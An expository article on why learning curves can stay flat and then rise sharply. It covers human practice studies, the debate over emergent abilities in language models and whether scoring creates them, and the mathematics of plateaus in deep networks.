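# Sudden jumps in learning curves: why accuracy can stay near zero and then rise fast

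## What a learning curve shows and when it counts as a jump

A learning curve plots performance against the amount of training, practice or feedback. Most learning curves rise fastest at the start and then level off, but some stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that solved under 1% of a family of puzzles for about 450 training steps, and then nearly all of them. Psychologists described flat stretches in human learning in the 1890s, and researchers now have several competing explanations for the pattern in neural networks.

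The flat part of such a curve is a plateau, and the moment when the score first rises visibly above it is lift-off. A rise counts as a jump when it takes much less training than the plateau before it. A climb from 1% to 99% over 400 steps is therefore a jump if the plateau lasted 4,000 steps, but not if it lasted 100. When lift-off appears to happen also depends on the scale of the axis. On an axis from 0 to 100%, an improvement from 0.01% to 0.5% is too small to see, even though it is fiftyfold.

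### The two axes

The vertical axis usually shows accuracy or loss. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Loss is a graded measure of error, which training reduces. If a model raises the probability it assigns to the correct answer from 3% to 30%, its loss falls, though it may still answer wrongly both times. Both accuracy and loss measure performance, which is only an indirect measure of learning. Yamaguchi and Logan (2014), in *Pushing Typists Back on the Learning Curve*, point out that people's curves also reflect temporary influences such as tiredness and motivation.

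The horizontal axis varies more, which causes a good deal of confusion. It can show training steps, training examples, model size or rounds of feedback. When it shows steps, the whole curve belongs to one model, and a jump means that this model changed quickly. When it shows the number of examples, each point is usually a separate model trained on a data set of that size, and a jump means that a certain amount of data is enough while slightly less is not. When it shows model size, each point is again a separate model, and a jump means that a larger model can do something a smaller one cannot. Often nobody has trained the sizes in between. Researchers also tend to plot size on a logarithmic axis, where a rise that looks abrupt may cover a tenfold increase in size.

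In *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, the control theorist Dmitry Novikov (2026) argues that calling a curve "exponential" means little without saying what it is plotted against. In his example from classical reinforcement learning, a program estimates how much reward it can expect. The error in its estimates shrinks exponentially with the number of recalculations but only as a power law with the number of real interactions, so the same learner has two differently shaped curves on the same task.

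### Where the feedback accumulates

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Novikov puts the number of weights in present networks at a million to a trillion. They are usually adjusted by gradient descent. At each training step, a program calculates which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, then moves each weight slightly in that direction. If the calculated slope (the gradient) is zero, the weights don't change.

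Most current language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of layers and give a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. Their characteristic operation, attention, computes how much weight to give the other available positions in the text when processing each position, then mixes in information from them in those proportions. This lets a word near the end of a paragraph depend directly on a name near its beginning.

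Each labelled training example includes the right answer. The loss measures the gap between that answer and the model's, and gradient descent narrows it. Even a completely wrong answer is informative, because the label shows what the model should have produced.

Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, but without giving the model the answer. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent that acts in an environment and has to find the sequence of actions with the greatest total reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each situation. In a language model, the network is the policy and each new piece of text is an action. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, and the reward is the number a scoring procedure gives it. Training makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. A sparse reward is given only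 for complete success, while a dense reward gives partial credit, for instance for the share of tests a program passes. Under a sparse reward, a failed rollout gets zero whether it was nearly right or nonsense.

Feedback can also accumulate outside the network. In a feedback loop with notes, the weights stay fixed. After an attempt, the system saves a lesson as text, such as a warning about a mistake, and later adds that text to the model's input. The lesson can take effect on the next attempt, and it is lost if someone deletes the file.

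A search loop instead keeps a pool of candidate solutions. A language model revises some of them, a scoring program tests the results, and the better ones stay in the pool for further revision. The model's weights need not change here either. Plots of such a search often show the best score found so far, which can only stay flat or rise. Some flat stretches and sudden rises therefore come from plotting the best score, and they should be interpreted differently from a jump in a trained model's average performance.

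### Three classic shapes

Most formulas for learning curves belong to one of three families. In the table, L is the learning level, from 0 (nothing learned) to 1 (everything learned), and t is the amount of training. The constants γ, η and μ set the speed, the positive constant a sets how much the power law slows down, and L₀ is the logistic curve's starting level.

| Shape | Learning level at time t | Rate of growth | Steepest point |
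|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 − e^(−γt) | γ(1 − L) | At the start |
| Power law | 1 − (1 + aηt)^(−1/a) | η(1 − L)^(1 + a) | At the start |
| Logistic | 1 / [1 + ((1 − L₀)/L₀) e^(−μt)] | μL(1 − L) | At L = 1/2, if L₀ is lower |

Novikov obtains all three from one model, in which a learner meets situations one at a time and the learning level is the probability that it has mastered the next one. Suppose there are K equally common situations and the learner masters each the first time it meets it. After t meetings, the expected share mastered is 1 − (1 − 1/K)^t, which is very nearly exponential. With a hundred situations, the level reaches about 63% after a hundred meetings and about 87% after two hundred. Each meeting reduces the unmastered share by the same fraction on average, so the gains shrink from the start.

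A power law appears when some situations are common and many others are rare. The learner masters the common ones almost at once and the rare ones only as they come up. If the frequency of the k-th most common situation falls as k^−(1 + β), the unmastered share falls as D^(−β/(1 + β)), where D is the number of encounters. When β = 1, halving the unmastered share takes four times as much experience. Human practice often produces curves like this. *Adjustment to Subtle Time Constraints and Power Law Learning*, a study of people picking out targets in a rapid stream of images, refers to a vast number of experiments on mental and motor skills in which the larger gains came early.

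Neither of these shapes has a slow start, because their growth depends only on how much remains to be learned, which is greatest at the beginning. Novikov extends the first model to a system that saves an answer when a situation first occurs and reuses it when the situation returns. This system has the same kind of curve. If written notes worked purely as a lookup table, a system that keeps them should therefore improve fastest in its early rounds, and a late jump would need some other cause. Novikov acknowledges that language models with external memory also match by meaning, which plain lookup does not do.

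The logistic curve differs by one factor, the extra L in its rate of growth, which means that what the learner has already mastered helps it master more. While L is tiny, growth is tiny too, and if L were exactly zero, it would never rise. If the level starts at 0.1% and μ = 0.02 per step, it reaches 1% after about 116 steps, 10% after 235, 50% after 345 and 99% after 575. An observer might place lift-off anywhere between 100 and 200 steps, depending on the plot. The inflection point, where the curve is steepest, comes at step 345, when half the learning is over. In everyday use, "inflection point" often means lift-off. The difference matters for predicting a jump, because the rise is already well under way by the true inflection point.

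A plain logistic also rises fairly gradually. In this example, the climb from 1% to 99% takes about four times as long as the flat part before it. A lower starting level lengthens the plateau, but the climb still takes roughly 9.2/μ steps. The plateau and the climb take equally long from a start of one in a million, and a plateau ten times as long as the climb would require a start near 10^−42. A logistic can therefore explain a slow start, but an abrupt rise after it probably requires a steeper growth law or an effect of the scoring.

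A good fit also does not identify the cause. Novikov shows that differences among learners, among situations and among the components of an optimisation problem can all generate the same power law, and that marking answers simply right or wrong can turn an exponential curve into a logistic one. Zhao (2026) similarly notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's loss to its size and training data, may summarise behaviour without a complete account of the mechanism. Novikov acknowledges that the model in the paper treats each situation as either mastered or not, and does not represent skill transfer or generalisation. One would want both in a model used to study whether one piece of knowledge makes another learnable.

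### Telegraph operators and the hidden work of a plateau

In work published in 1899, William Bryan and Noble Harter followed people learning telegraphic code and found stretches of practice during which measured performance hardly improved before rising again. They proposed that the skill was being reorganised during these plateaus in a way the measurements didn't show. A beginner deals with single letters, a better operator with words, and an expert with whole phrases. On this account, practice during a plateau builds the larger units that later make the operator faster.

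Modern research on typing offers decent evidence that experts work in larger units. Novices read a letter, look for its key and press it, while skilled typists read a word and prepare its keystrokes together. Yamaguchi and Logan compared how skilled typists typed real words and words with scrambled letters, which kept them from using familiar groupings. They concluded that typists' use of larger units depends on whether the material allows such grouping. Because the typists were already skilled when the experiment began, it doesn't show whether the change from small units to larger ones caused the plateaus in telegraphy. Those plateaus might also come from averaging, since Novikov notes that averaging different curves, over several learners or several skills, can produce a plateau by itself.

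A flat stretch may also mean that performance has reached its limit. An article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science* distinguishes plateaus, which a learner can leave, from asymptotes, which are real limits on performance, and argues that the two call for different questions and remedies. Forgetting alone can create such a limit. In one version of Novikov's model, the learner masters a situation with probability w when it occurs and forgets it with probability u, and the level settles at w/(w + u). With w = 0.3 and u = 0.1, it settles at 75%, however long practice continues. While a curve is still flat, its shape alone may not show whether the learner is at a plateau or an asymptote. Machine learning researchers face the same difficulty when they decide whether to stop a training run.

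### Candidate explanations

The explanations for late jumps are compatible, and a single curve may need more than one. The score may hide steady improvement because it counts only complete success. The rate of improvement may depend on how much skill the learner already has, so a learner that starts with very little may take a long time to show progress. Successes may be too rare to learn from: Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, found that reinforcement learning stalls when a model never samples a correct answer. A task may also need several pieces of knowledge at once, so a learner missing only one can still score zero. Bryan and Harter's hidden reorganisation is easier to test in a neural network than in a telegraph operator, because researchers can examine the weights directly and look for a progress measure, a quantity that changes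 steadily while the main score stays flat.

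## Re-scoring studies: how the choice of score can make a jump

A score that counts only complete success can stay near zero while a learner improves steadily at every part of a task. Suppose a task has ten steps and the learner earns credit only by getting all ten right. If it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it earns credit with probability p^10.

| Accuracy per step | Average number of steps right | Whole-task accuracy | Chance that 100 attempts all fail |
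|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 | 91% |
| 0.7 | 7 | 0.028 | 6% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0.107 | 0.001% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.349 | Practically zero |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.599 | Practically zero |

On a ten-step task, raising per-step accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7 adds less than 3 percentage points to whole-task accuracy, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 24. The slope of the curve is 10p^9, where p is per-step accuracy, so an extra percentage point of per-step accuracy adds about 0.02 points at p = 0.5 and 3.9 points at p = 0.9. On a logarithmic vertical axis, the early gains look bigger, because going from 0.5 to 0.7 multiplies whole-task accuracy by 29, while going from 0.9 to 0.95 multiplies it by only 1.7.

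How abrupt the rise looks also depends on how per-step accuracy grows. If it climbs at a constant rate from 0 to 1, accuracy on a ten-step task stays below 1% for the first 63% of training and takes another 36% to get from 1% to 90%, so the rise is gradual. With a hundred steps, the plateau takes up about 95% of training and the climb only 4%. But learners usually slow down as they approach perfection. If the per-step error shrinks exponentially, the climb on the hundred-step task takes slightly longer than the plateau, and even with ten thousand steps the plateau is only twice as long as the climb. An all-or-nothing score therefore easily explains a slow start, but it explains a very sharp rise only if there are many steps and the learner keeps improving at nearly full speed.

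A pass mark can bend the curve of a one-step task too. Novikov's remark that right-or-wrong marking turns an exponential curve into a logistic one is easy to reproduce. Let the typical error after training time t be x₀e^(−γt), let single attempts vary around it by a random factor, and count an attempt as right if its error is below τ. If the logarithm of the random factor follows a logistic distribution with spread s, the share of right attempts is

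1 / [1 + e^(−(γt − ln(x₀/τ))/s)].

This is a logistic curve that reaches one half at t = ln(x₀/τ)/γ. It gets steeper as the attempts vary less, and becomes a vertical step when they don't vary.

Novikov adds that switching from time to speed has the same effect. Suppose a job takes 100 seconds at first, and the time falls exponentially toward 1 second. Once the learner has achieved 63% of the possible reduction, the job takes 37 seconds, but speed has risen only from 1% to 2.7% of its final value. Plotting the same sessions as speeds instead of times therefore makes the early period, when times fall fastest, look like a plateau.

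### What zero successes can rule out

If the true success rate is 3%, the chance that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.97^100, or about 5%. More generally, if n independent attempts all fail, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. A score of zero on a 100-question test is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

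A learner can therefore improve a great deal while its measured accuracy stays at zero. If it goes from one success in a million attempts to one in a hundred, its success rate has risen ten-thousandfold, but it still has a 37% chance of scoring zero out of 100. At the earlier rate, it would take about three million attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing even one success, which is why researchers who try to forecast jumps sample so heavily.

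### Abilities that appeared with model size

In the early 2020s, the best-known jumps in machine learning were on plots against model size. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of them in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extending the smaller models' results could not have predicted it. The horizontal axis of their plots shows the amount of computation used to train each model.

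Several examples came from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tasks. On arithmetic problems with two- and three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (weights), and Google's LaMDA models scored close to zero until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did substantially better.

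Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, took a larger model. GPT-3 did no better than chance at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, which has a similar design, later beat chance at 540 billion. Wei and colleagues expected that better training data could produce the same ability in a smaller model.

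They themselves also noted that exact matching on a long answer may disguise compounding small improvements as emergence. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they measured cross-entropy loss, a graded error, and found that it was already improving among small models whose accuracy was flat. They still thought scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, because it doesn't explain why the quality of intermediate steps should rise suddenly, and because jumps also occurred in classification tasks, which don't require a long answer.

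### The same answers under different scores

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, derived predictions from the idea that the choice of score can create a jump, and tested them. Their mathematical model assumes that the loss per token (a word or word fragment) falls smoothly with the number of parameters N as (N/c)^α, where c is a constant and α is negative. The probability of getting one token right is then exp(−(N/c)^α), and the probability of getting all L tokens of an answer right is about exp(−L(N/c)^α). The average number of wrong tokens, L[1 − exp(−(N/c)^α)], changes much more gradually with N than the probability of getting the whole answer right.

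The formula treats tokens as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false. When one mistake tends to cause others, mistakes cluster in fewer answers, so more answers are fully right than the formula predicts. For any answer length L, the formula also requires the loss per token to fall by a factor of about 44 for accuracy to rise from 1% to 90%. A longer answer moves this climb towards larger models but does not make it narrower on a logarithmic size axis.

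"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" first tested four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped with model size. When the same answers were scored by token edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct an answer, the jump became a smooth improvement. This is the clearest part of the evidence, because only the score changed. Using more test problems had a similar effect even under plain accuracy, since it showed that small models that had seemed unable to do the arithmetic were above chance.

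Next they checked which metrics the published jumps had occurred under. They screened BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics by dividing the total change in a score by its typical change between neighbouring model sizes. This flagged possible emergence under at most 5 of them. In Jason Wei's hand-annotated list of emergent abilities, only 4 of the 39 metrics appeared, and more than 92% of the cases used either exact string match or multiple choice grade. Multiple choice grade is 1 if the model puts the most probability on the correct option and 0 otherwise.

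The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench results use those two metrics, since a widely used metric will show more jumps whatever their cause. Re-scoring individual cases gives better evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which LaMDA had jumped under multiple choice grade and found that the jumps disappeared when they used the Brier score, which is the squared gap between a model's probabilities and the right answer.

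Schaeffer and colleagues also produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. In one family of networks trained to compress and rebuild pictures, the average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. When the researchers counted only pictures rebuilt to within a fixed error, the same networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. Transformers that classified handwritten characters showed a similar jump when they got credit only for labelling a whole sequence correctly. The researchers concluded that some claimed emergent abilities are mirages, but said they were not ruling out real ones.

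### Why exact success can still matter

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei replied that people often want exact success. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 needs 38, and partial credit for 37 seems arbitrary and unhelpful. In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, Boaz Barak makes a related point using the example of an athlete in training, whose jump height grows gradually but whose chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply. Barak argues that a long piece of reasoning is like a row of such hurdles, and that before a model can do a task, nobody may know how to break it into parts of predictable difficulty.

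Both replies seem right to me as far as they go, but they concern usefulness.

A system can become useful within a short stretch of training even if nothing inside it changes abruptly, and the re-analysis doesn't show otherwise. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, the computer scientist Tianshi Li objected that the re-analysis doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will improve abruptly, or when. Wei similarly said that a smooth substitute score would be very valuable if it predicted exact success in larger models, but that there was no substantial evidence yet that it could.

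### Jumps that survive a graded score

Some jumps remain after re-scoring. Wei pointed to transliteration from the International Phonetic Alphabet, where even the cross-entropy loss has a large kink, and to tasks on which several partial-credit scores rise sharply at the same model size.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted test results against pretraining loss, the average error in predicting the next token, instead of model size. Size had become a poor guide to performance, since a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model with more and better-filtered training text could beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU. They trained more than 30 models on the same body of text and evaluated them on 12 tests. On eight tests, performance improved from the beginning. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval,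 and math word problems in two languages), it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2.

Du and colleagues repeated the analysis for the two exams using the probability that the model gave to the correct option. This graded score was also flat above the threshold. The Brier score did improve there, but they argue that this need not mean progress. On questions with four options, a model that puts all its probability on a randomly chosen option has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that spreads its probability evenly scores 0.75 (lower is better). Both give the correct option an average probability of 25%, so the second model is only less overconfident. This effect could explain some of the smoothness that Schaeffer and colleagues found in LaMDA.

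The result is good evidence for a real plateau but weaker evidence for a jump, because performance climbed gradually once it rose above chance. The probability of the correct option can also fail to reflect what a model knows. A model that knows the relevant history but hasn't learned to answer with a letter might score near chance on either measure.

*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) tracked how well models distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences during pretraining, using both accuracy and the difference between the two sentences' log-probabilities. For most of the grammatical phenomena, the two measures generally rose over the same interval. If the models had been improving steadily while accuracy stayed flat, the log-probability difference should have started growing well before accuracy did.

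*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, change abruptly at the same time. This agreement makes it less likely that the jump is an artefact of any one measure, though measures of the same model's text may well move together for a shared reason.

Even a continuous score such as probability can make steady change in a model's raw scores look like a plateau followed by a jump. Language models compute a raw score, or logit, for each token and convert the logits into probabilities using softmax. With two options, if the first option's logit minus the second's is z, the first option's probability is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Raising z from −5 to −2.5 lifts that probability from 0.7% to 7.6%, while an equal rise from −1.25 to 1.25 lifts it from 22% to 78%.

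Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026), in *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, attribute some sharp jumps to this conversion. They trained five models further on ten sentences whose correct ending had a close alternative, such as "shame" and "guilt". They tracked a continuous score built from the words' probabilities and the similarity between their internal representations, and it sometimes jumped in a single training step. On several sentences, the jumps persisted when the researchers froze the word representations, so a sudden rearrangement of those representations can't have caused them. But other parts of the models were still changing, and ten hand-picked sentences are limited evidence.

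### Averages that hide jumps and averages that create plateaus

Averaging over learners can hide a jump. Suppose a hundred people each discover a rule on a different trial, over a hundred trials, and each person's accuracy goes from 0 to 100% at once. Their average accuracy rises by only one percentage point per trial. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* warns of this in studies of rule learning, where the average mixes people who have found the rule with people who haven't.

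A smooth group average can hide abrupt changes in individuals. *Slow or sudden* traces this warning in animal research to Krechevsky in the 1930s and Estes in the 1950s. Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam examined it in detail in 2004 and found that individual animals often changed abruptly even though the group average was smooth.

Harris fitted curves to the responses of individual rats learning to approach a food dispenser. The rats often began responding late, but their responding then increased relatively gradually. A model in which learning grows exponentially from the first trial, and the rat responds only once learning passes a threshold, fitted each animal as well as the more flexible curve that Gallistel and colleagues had suggested. In that model the threshold is in the animal, and it hides early learning much as a pass mark does.

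Neural networks of the same design can differ, as individual learners do, when they are trained with different random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes chance elements of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers on addition with hundreds of seeds at each size, then tested them on longer problems than they had seen. At many sizes, the runs formed a successful cluster and a failing one. As size increased, the share of successful runs and the mean accuracy rose gradually, while the most common result jumped from low to high. A researcher who trains one model per size would probably see a jump, at a size that depends partly on chance.

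Zhao and colleagues still found two clusters when they replaced accuracy with a continuous score, the highest loss on any token of the answer, so exact matching didn't create them. They found the same in a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, whose final layers they reset 80 times before training it further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU questions in the mixture, most runs didn't even produce a valid answer. With 10%, some runs learned the format and others stayed near zero, and above 20% they all learned it. Two clusters also appeared in the loss. These results come from finished models, so they show that a model can end up clearly with or without a skill, but not how quickly a successful run acquired it.

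Averaging can also do the opposite and create the artificial plateaus that Novikov describes. Suppose half of a class masters a skill around trial 20 and the other half around trial 80. The class average stays near 50% for most of the trials in between, though no student performs at that level. Averaging one learner's scores across different skills can have the same effect. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao therefore recommends separating easy questions from hard ones before calling a rise emergent. Zhao also recommends trying a continuous score and varying the prompts.

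### When the loss itself stays flat

Re-scoring can explain a jump only if some graded measure of the answers improves during the plateau. In some small networks, the loss itself stays nearly flat and then drops. Barak and colleagues found this with parity, a task in which a network sees a string of zeros and ones and has to work out whether the number of ones in certain positions is even or odd, without being told which positions count. If the digits are random, knowing all but one of the relevant digits still leaves the answer at even odds, so partial knowledge doesn't improve any score. Error and loss both fell abruptly, although the weights on the relevant positions had been growing more gradually.

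## Mathematical theory: why growth from a small start looks flat and then steep

A network can follow the same learning rule from start to finish and still produce a long plateau in its loss. It is enough that the speed of learning depends on how much the network has already learned. Suppose u measures progress on some skill, and that while u is small it grows at the rate u^q, for a fixed exponent q. The time it needs to grow from a starting value u₀ to a visible level c is then

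ln(c/u₀) if q = 1, and (u₀^(1 − q) − c^(1 − q))/(q − 1) otherwise.

If q is below 1, this time stays under a fixed limit however small u₀ is. Making u₀ a thousand times smaller adds 6.9 time units if q = 1, and makes the plateau about a thousand times longer if q = 2. Growth of this kind occurs in networks with small weights, in the search for a pattern hidden among many irrelevant inputs, and in learning from reward. The exponent and the reason for the slow start differ between these cases.

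### Two layers of small weights

A simple example is a network that multiplies its input by a weight w₁ and then by a second weight w₂. The correct output is s times the input. If the squared inputs average one, the loss is (s − w₁w₂)²/2. Gradient descent changes w₁ at a rate proportional to w₂(s − w₁w₂), and w₂ at a rate proportional to w₁(s − w₁w₂). Each weight's rate of change therefore depends on the size of the other weight, so when both are near zero, both change slowly, even though the error is close to its largest value during training.

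If the two weights start equal, they stay equal, and their product u obeys

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u),

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. While u is small, its growth is proportional to u itself, so q = 1. The time to get from u₀ to u is

t = (τ/2s) ln[u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u))].

This is a logistic curve. With s = 1, u reaches half its final value after about 3.45τ if it starts from u₀ = 0.001, and after about 6.9τ if it starts from u₀ = 0.000001. The rise from 10% to 90% takes about 2.2τ in both cases. Most of the early growth barely changes the loss, which falls by less than 2% while u increases tenfold from 0.001 to 0.01.

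A network with only one weight w has no plateau. It obeys τ dw/dt = s − w, so w grows fastest at the beginning and reaches half its final value after 0.69τ from any small start. The plateau in deeper networks comes from multiplying one trainable weight by another.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived these equations for two-layer linear networks with many inputs and outputs. A second layer changes how a linear network learns, but it doesn't let the network compute anything that one layer couldn't, because the network only multiplies and adds. Saxe and colleagues split a task into components, each of which pairs a pattern across the inputs with a pattern across the outputs. The strength s of a component measures how closely the two patterns go together in the training data. (The strengths are the singular values of the input-output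 correlation matrix.) Each component follows the equation above with its own s, so the network learns stronger components first.

The exact solution requires uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, equal starting strength in the two layers, and components that don't interfere with one another at the start. To see how much these conditions matter, Saxe and colleagues simulated networks that started from small random weights and learned 32 items, each with 1,000 features generated from a branching tree. The formula approximated the simulated curves reasonably well. It also worked for a network that passed its internal values through tanh, an S-shaped function, but they warned that this probably depends on the task.

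### More layers make the jump sharper

The plateau of a logistic curve lengthens only with the logarithm of the starting value. Additional layers change this. If D layers of weights all start equal, and u is now the product of all D weights, the equation that Saxe and colleagues derived becomes

τ du/dt = D u^(2 − 2/D) (s − u).

The exponent q is therefore 1 for two layers, 4/3 for three and 3/2 for four, and it approaches 2 as layers are added. Integrating the equation with s = 1 gives the following times, in units of τ.

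| Layers of weights | Growth law | To half-height from 0.001 | To half-height from one in a million | Rise from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − u | 0.69 | 0.69 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 2u(1 − u) | 3.45 | 6.9 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 3u^(4/3)(1 − u) | 9.1 | 99 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 4u^(3/2)(1 − u) | 16 | 500 | 1.8 |

With three layers and a starting value one millionth of the final value, the wait to reach half the final value is about fifty times as long as the rise. Depth may therefore be one source of the steeper growth law that an abrupt jump seems to require.

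These formulas describe linear networks, but useful networks are nonlinear. Rawal and DeWeese (2026) proved a similar law for networks with smooth nonlinearities in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*. In their setup, the first r layers start with weights of a small size ε, and the remaining layers start with weights of ordinary size. The length of the first plateau doesn't depend on ε when r = 1, grows as ln(1/ε) when r = 2, and grows as ε^(−(r − 2)) when r is 3 or more. Halving ε therefore makes the plateau twice as long with three small layers and eight times as long with five. The total number of layers and their width affect only the constant factor.

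Rawal and DeWeese tested the law for values of r from 1 to 6. For each r, they set the unknown constant using one starting scale, then predicted the waits at the other scales. The predictions closely matched simulated training. A very deep network can therefore avoid a long plateau if few of its layers start small. The proof requires some linear correlation between the labels and the inputs, so it doesn't explain the plateau in the parity task, which has no such correlation.

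### Saddle points and staircases

The two-weight network has a saddle point at w₁ = w₂ = 0, where the slope of the loss is zero. From there, the loss falls if both weights increase together and rises if one increases while the other decreases. Under plain gradient descent, a network that starts exactly at the saddle never leaves, and one that starts nearby leaves slowly because the slope there is small. Random noise in training can also push a network away from such a point, as some accounts of grokking propose.

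A task with several components can produce a staircase, in which the loss alternates between plateaus and drops. For example, if two components have strengths 1 and 0.5 and both start from 0.000001, the two-layer formula predicts that the stronger one reaches 90% of its final value at 8.0τ, and the weaker one doesn't reach 10% of its own until 10.9τ. In between, the loss hardly moves. If both start from 0.001, the weaker component reaches 10% at 4.0τ, before the stronger one reaches 90% at 4.6τ, so the two rises overlap and the plateau between them disappears. A staircase therefore requires a small enough start as well as components of different strengths.

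During the middle plateau, the network sits close to a second saddle point. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, explain why such points exist in many kinds of network. Two units in a layer with identical weights receive identical updates, so they stay identical and together do no more than one unit could. A unit whose weights are all zero can likewise stay at zero. A wide network can therefore act as a narrower one, and where the narrower network would reach its best solution, the slope of the loss is zero for the wide network too. The wide network can usually reduce its loss further by bringing another unit into use. Researchers call the resulting sequence of plateaus and drops saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

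Zhang and colleagues found two mechanisms that make units or components grow one after another. In linear networks, the data determine the order, because stronger components grow faster. In networks whose units respond to the square of their weights, the random starting values determine the order. A simple version of the second mechanism is dv/dt = v². If one unit starts at 0.010 and another at 0.009, the first reaches 1 at t = 99, when the second has reached only 0.083. If growth were proportional to v, the second would still be at 90% of the first.

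This difference leads to predictions that Zhang and colleagues could check in simulations:

- Adding units should hardly affect a linear network, but it should shorten the plateaus in a simplified form of attention, because the best starting values lie closer together in a larger random sample. It did.
- Making all components equally strong should remove every plateau in a linear network except the first. In the attention model it should shorten the plateaus without removing them. Both results came out as expected.
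- A linear network with large starting weights that imitate a narrower network should have no plateau at the beginning but should still have later ones. The simulations showed this too, although researchers had usually associated plateaus with small starting weights.

The third result shows that starting near zero is not the same as having plateaus. The plateaus come from the network staying close to what a narrower network can do.

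The theory also has exceptions. Networks with large, fully random starting weights generally don't go from saddle to saddle. Tanh networks start out much like linear ones, but Zhang and colleagues argue that they probably don't follow the same sequence afterwards. Zhang and colleagues analyse how training moves between saddles only for two-layer networks, though they saw similar behaviour in simulations of deeper ones. For deep networks with the common ReLU nonlinearity, which replaces negative values with zero, Bantzis et al. (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, suggest but do not prove that training follows a sequence of saddles. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) also describes it as an open question whether the pattern holds throughout training, especially in deeper networks.

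Rawal and DeWeese found that when a network has a single output, several features of the task leave the first saddle together rather than one after another. Near that saddle the network behaves almost linearly, and a linear network with one output needs only one unit to compute any function it can represent. There is no narrower network for it to behave like first, so no staircase appears at that stage. A single visible jump can therefore correspond to several new features.

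The small-weight explanation is easy to test because researchers choose the starting weights. If multiplying those weights by ten leaves the plateau the same length, the explanation is wrong for that network. Researchers can also measure the growing component directly. In a two-layer network, its logarithm should rise linearly during the plateau, and a component that stayed fixed until the plateau ended would count against the theory. Applying these results to large language models takes more care, because the derivations assume plain gradient descent with very small steps, while language-model training usually relies on optimisers that rescale each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. This rescaling can shorten a plateau that exists only because the gradients are small.

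### Searching for a hidden direction

A plateau can also arise when the weights have an ordinary size but point the wrong way. Suppose each input consists of N independent draws from a normal distribution, and the label depends only on one weighted sum of them. The weights in that sum define a hidden direction. The learner has its own weight vector of fixed length and must rotate it to point in that direction. The overlap m between the two is 1 when they agree and 0 when they are perpendicular. In many dimensions, a random start is almost perpendicular to the hidden direction, with an overlap of about 1/√N, or 0.018 for N = 3,000.

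*Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) derives how long the rotation takes when the learner uses each example for one step and then discards it. The time depends on k, which the paper calls the information exponent. Near m = 0, the average loss falls below its uninformed value by an amount whose lowest power of m is m^k. The overlap therefore grows at a rate proportional to m^(k − 1), so q = k − 1. With k = 3 and an overlap of 0.018, the learner has removed only about six millionths of the removable loss, which is too little to see in any graded version of the same loss.

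The exponent depends on the function f that turns the hidden combination x into a label. For normally distributed inputs, f can be written as a sum of a constant and Hermite polynomials (x, x² − 1, x³ − 3x and so on), which are uncorrelated with one another. The number k is the lowest nonzero degree that appears in this sum. The table omits constant factors and some logarithmic factors.

| Information exponent k | Example of f | Examples needed, in order of magnitude | Value for N = 3,000 |
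|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x, x³, ReLU | N | 3,000 |
| 2 | x² | N ln N | 24,000 |
| 3 | x³ − 3x | N² | 9 million |
| 4 | x⁴ − 6x² + 3 | N³ | 27 billion |

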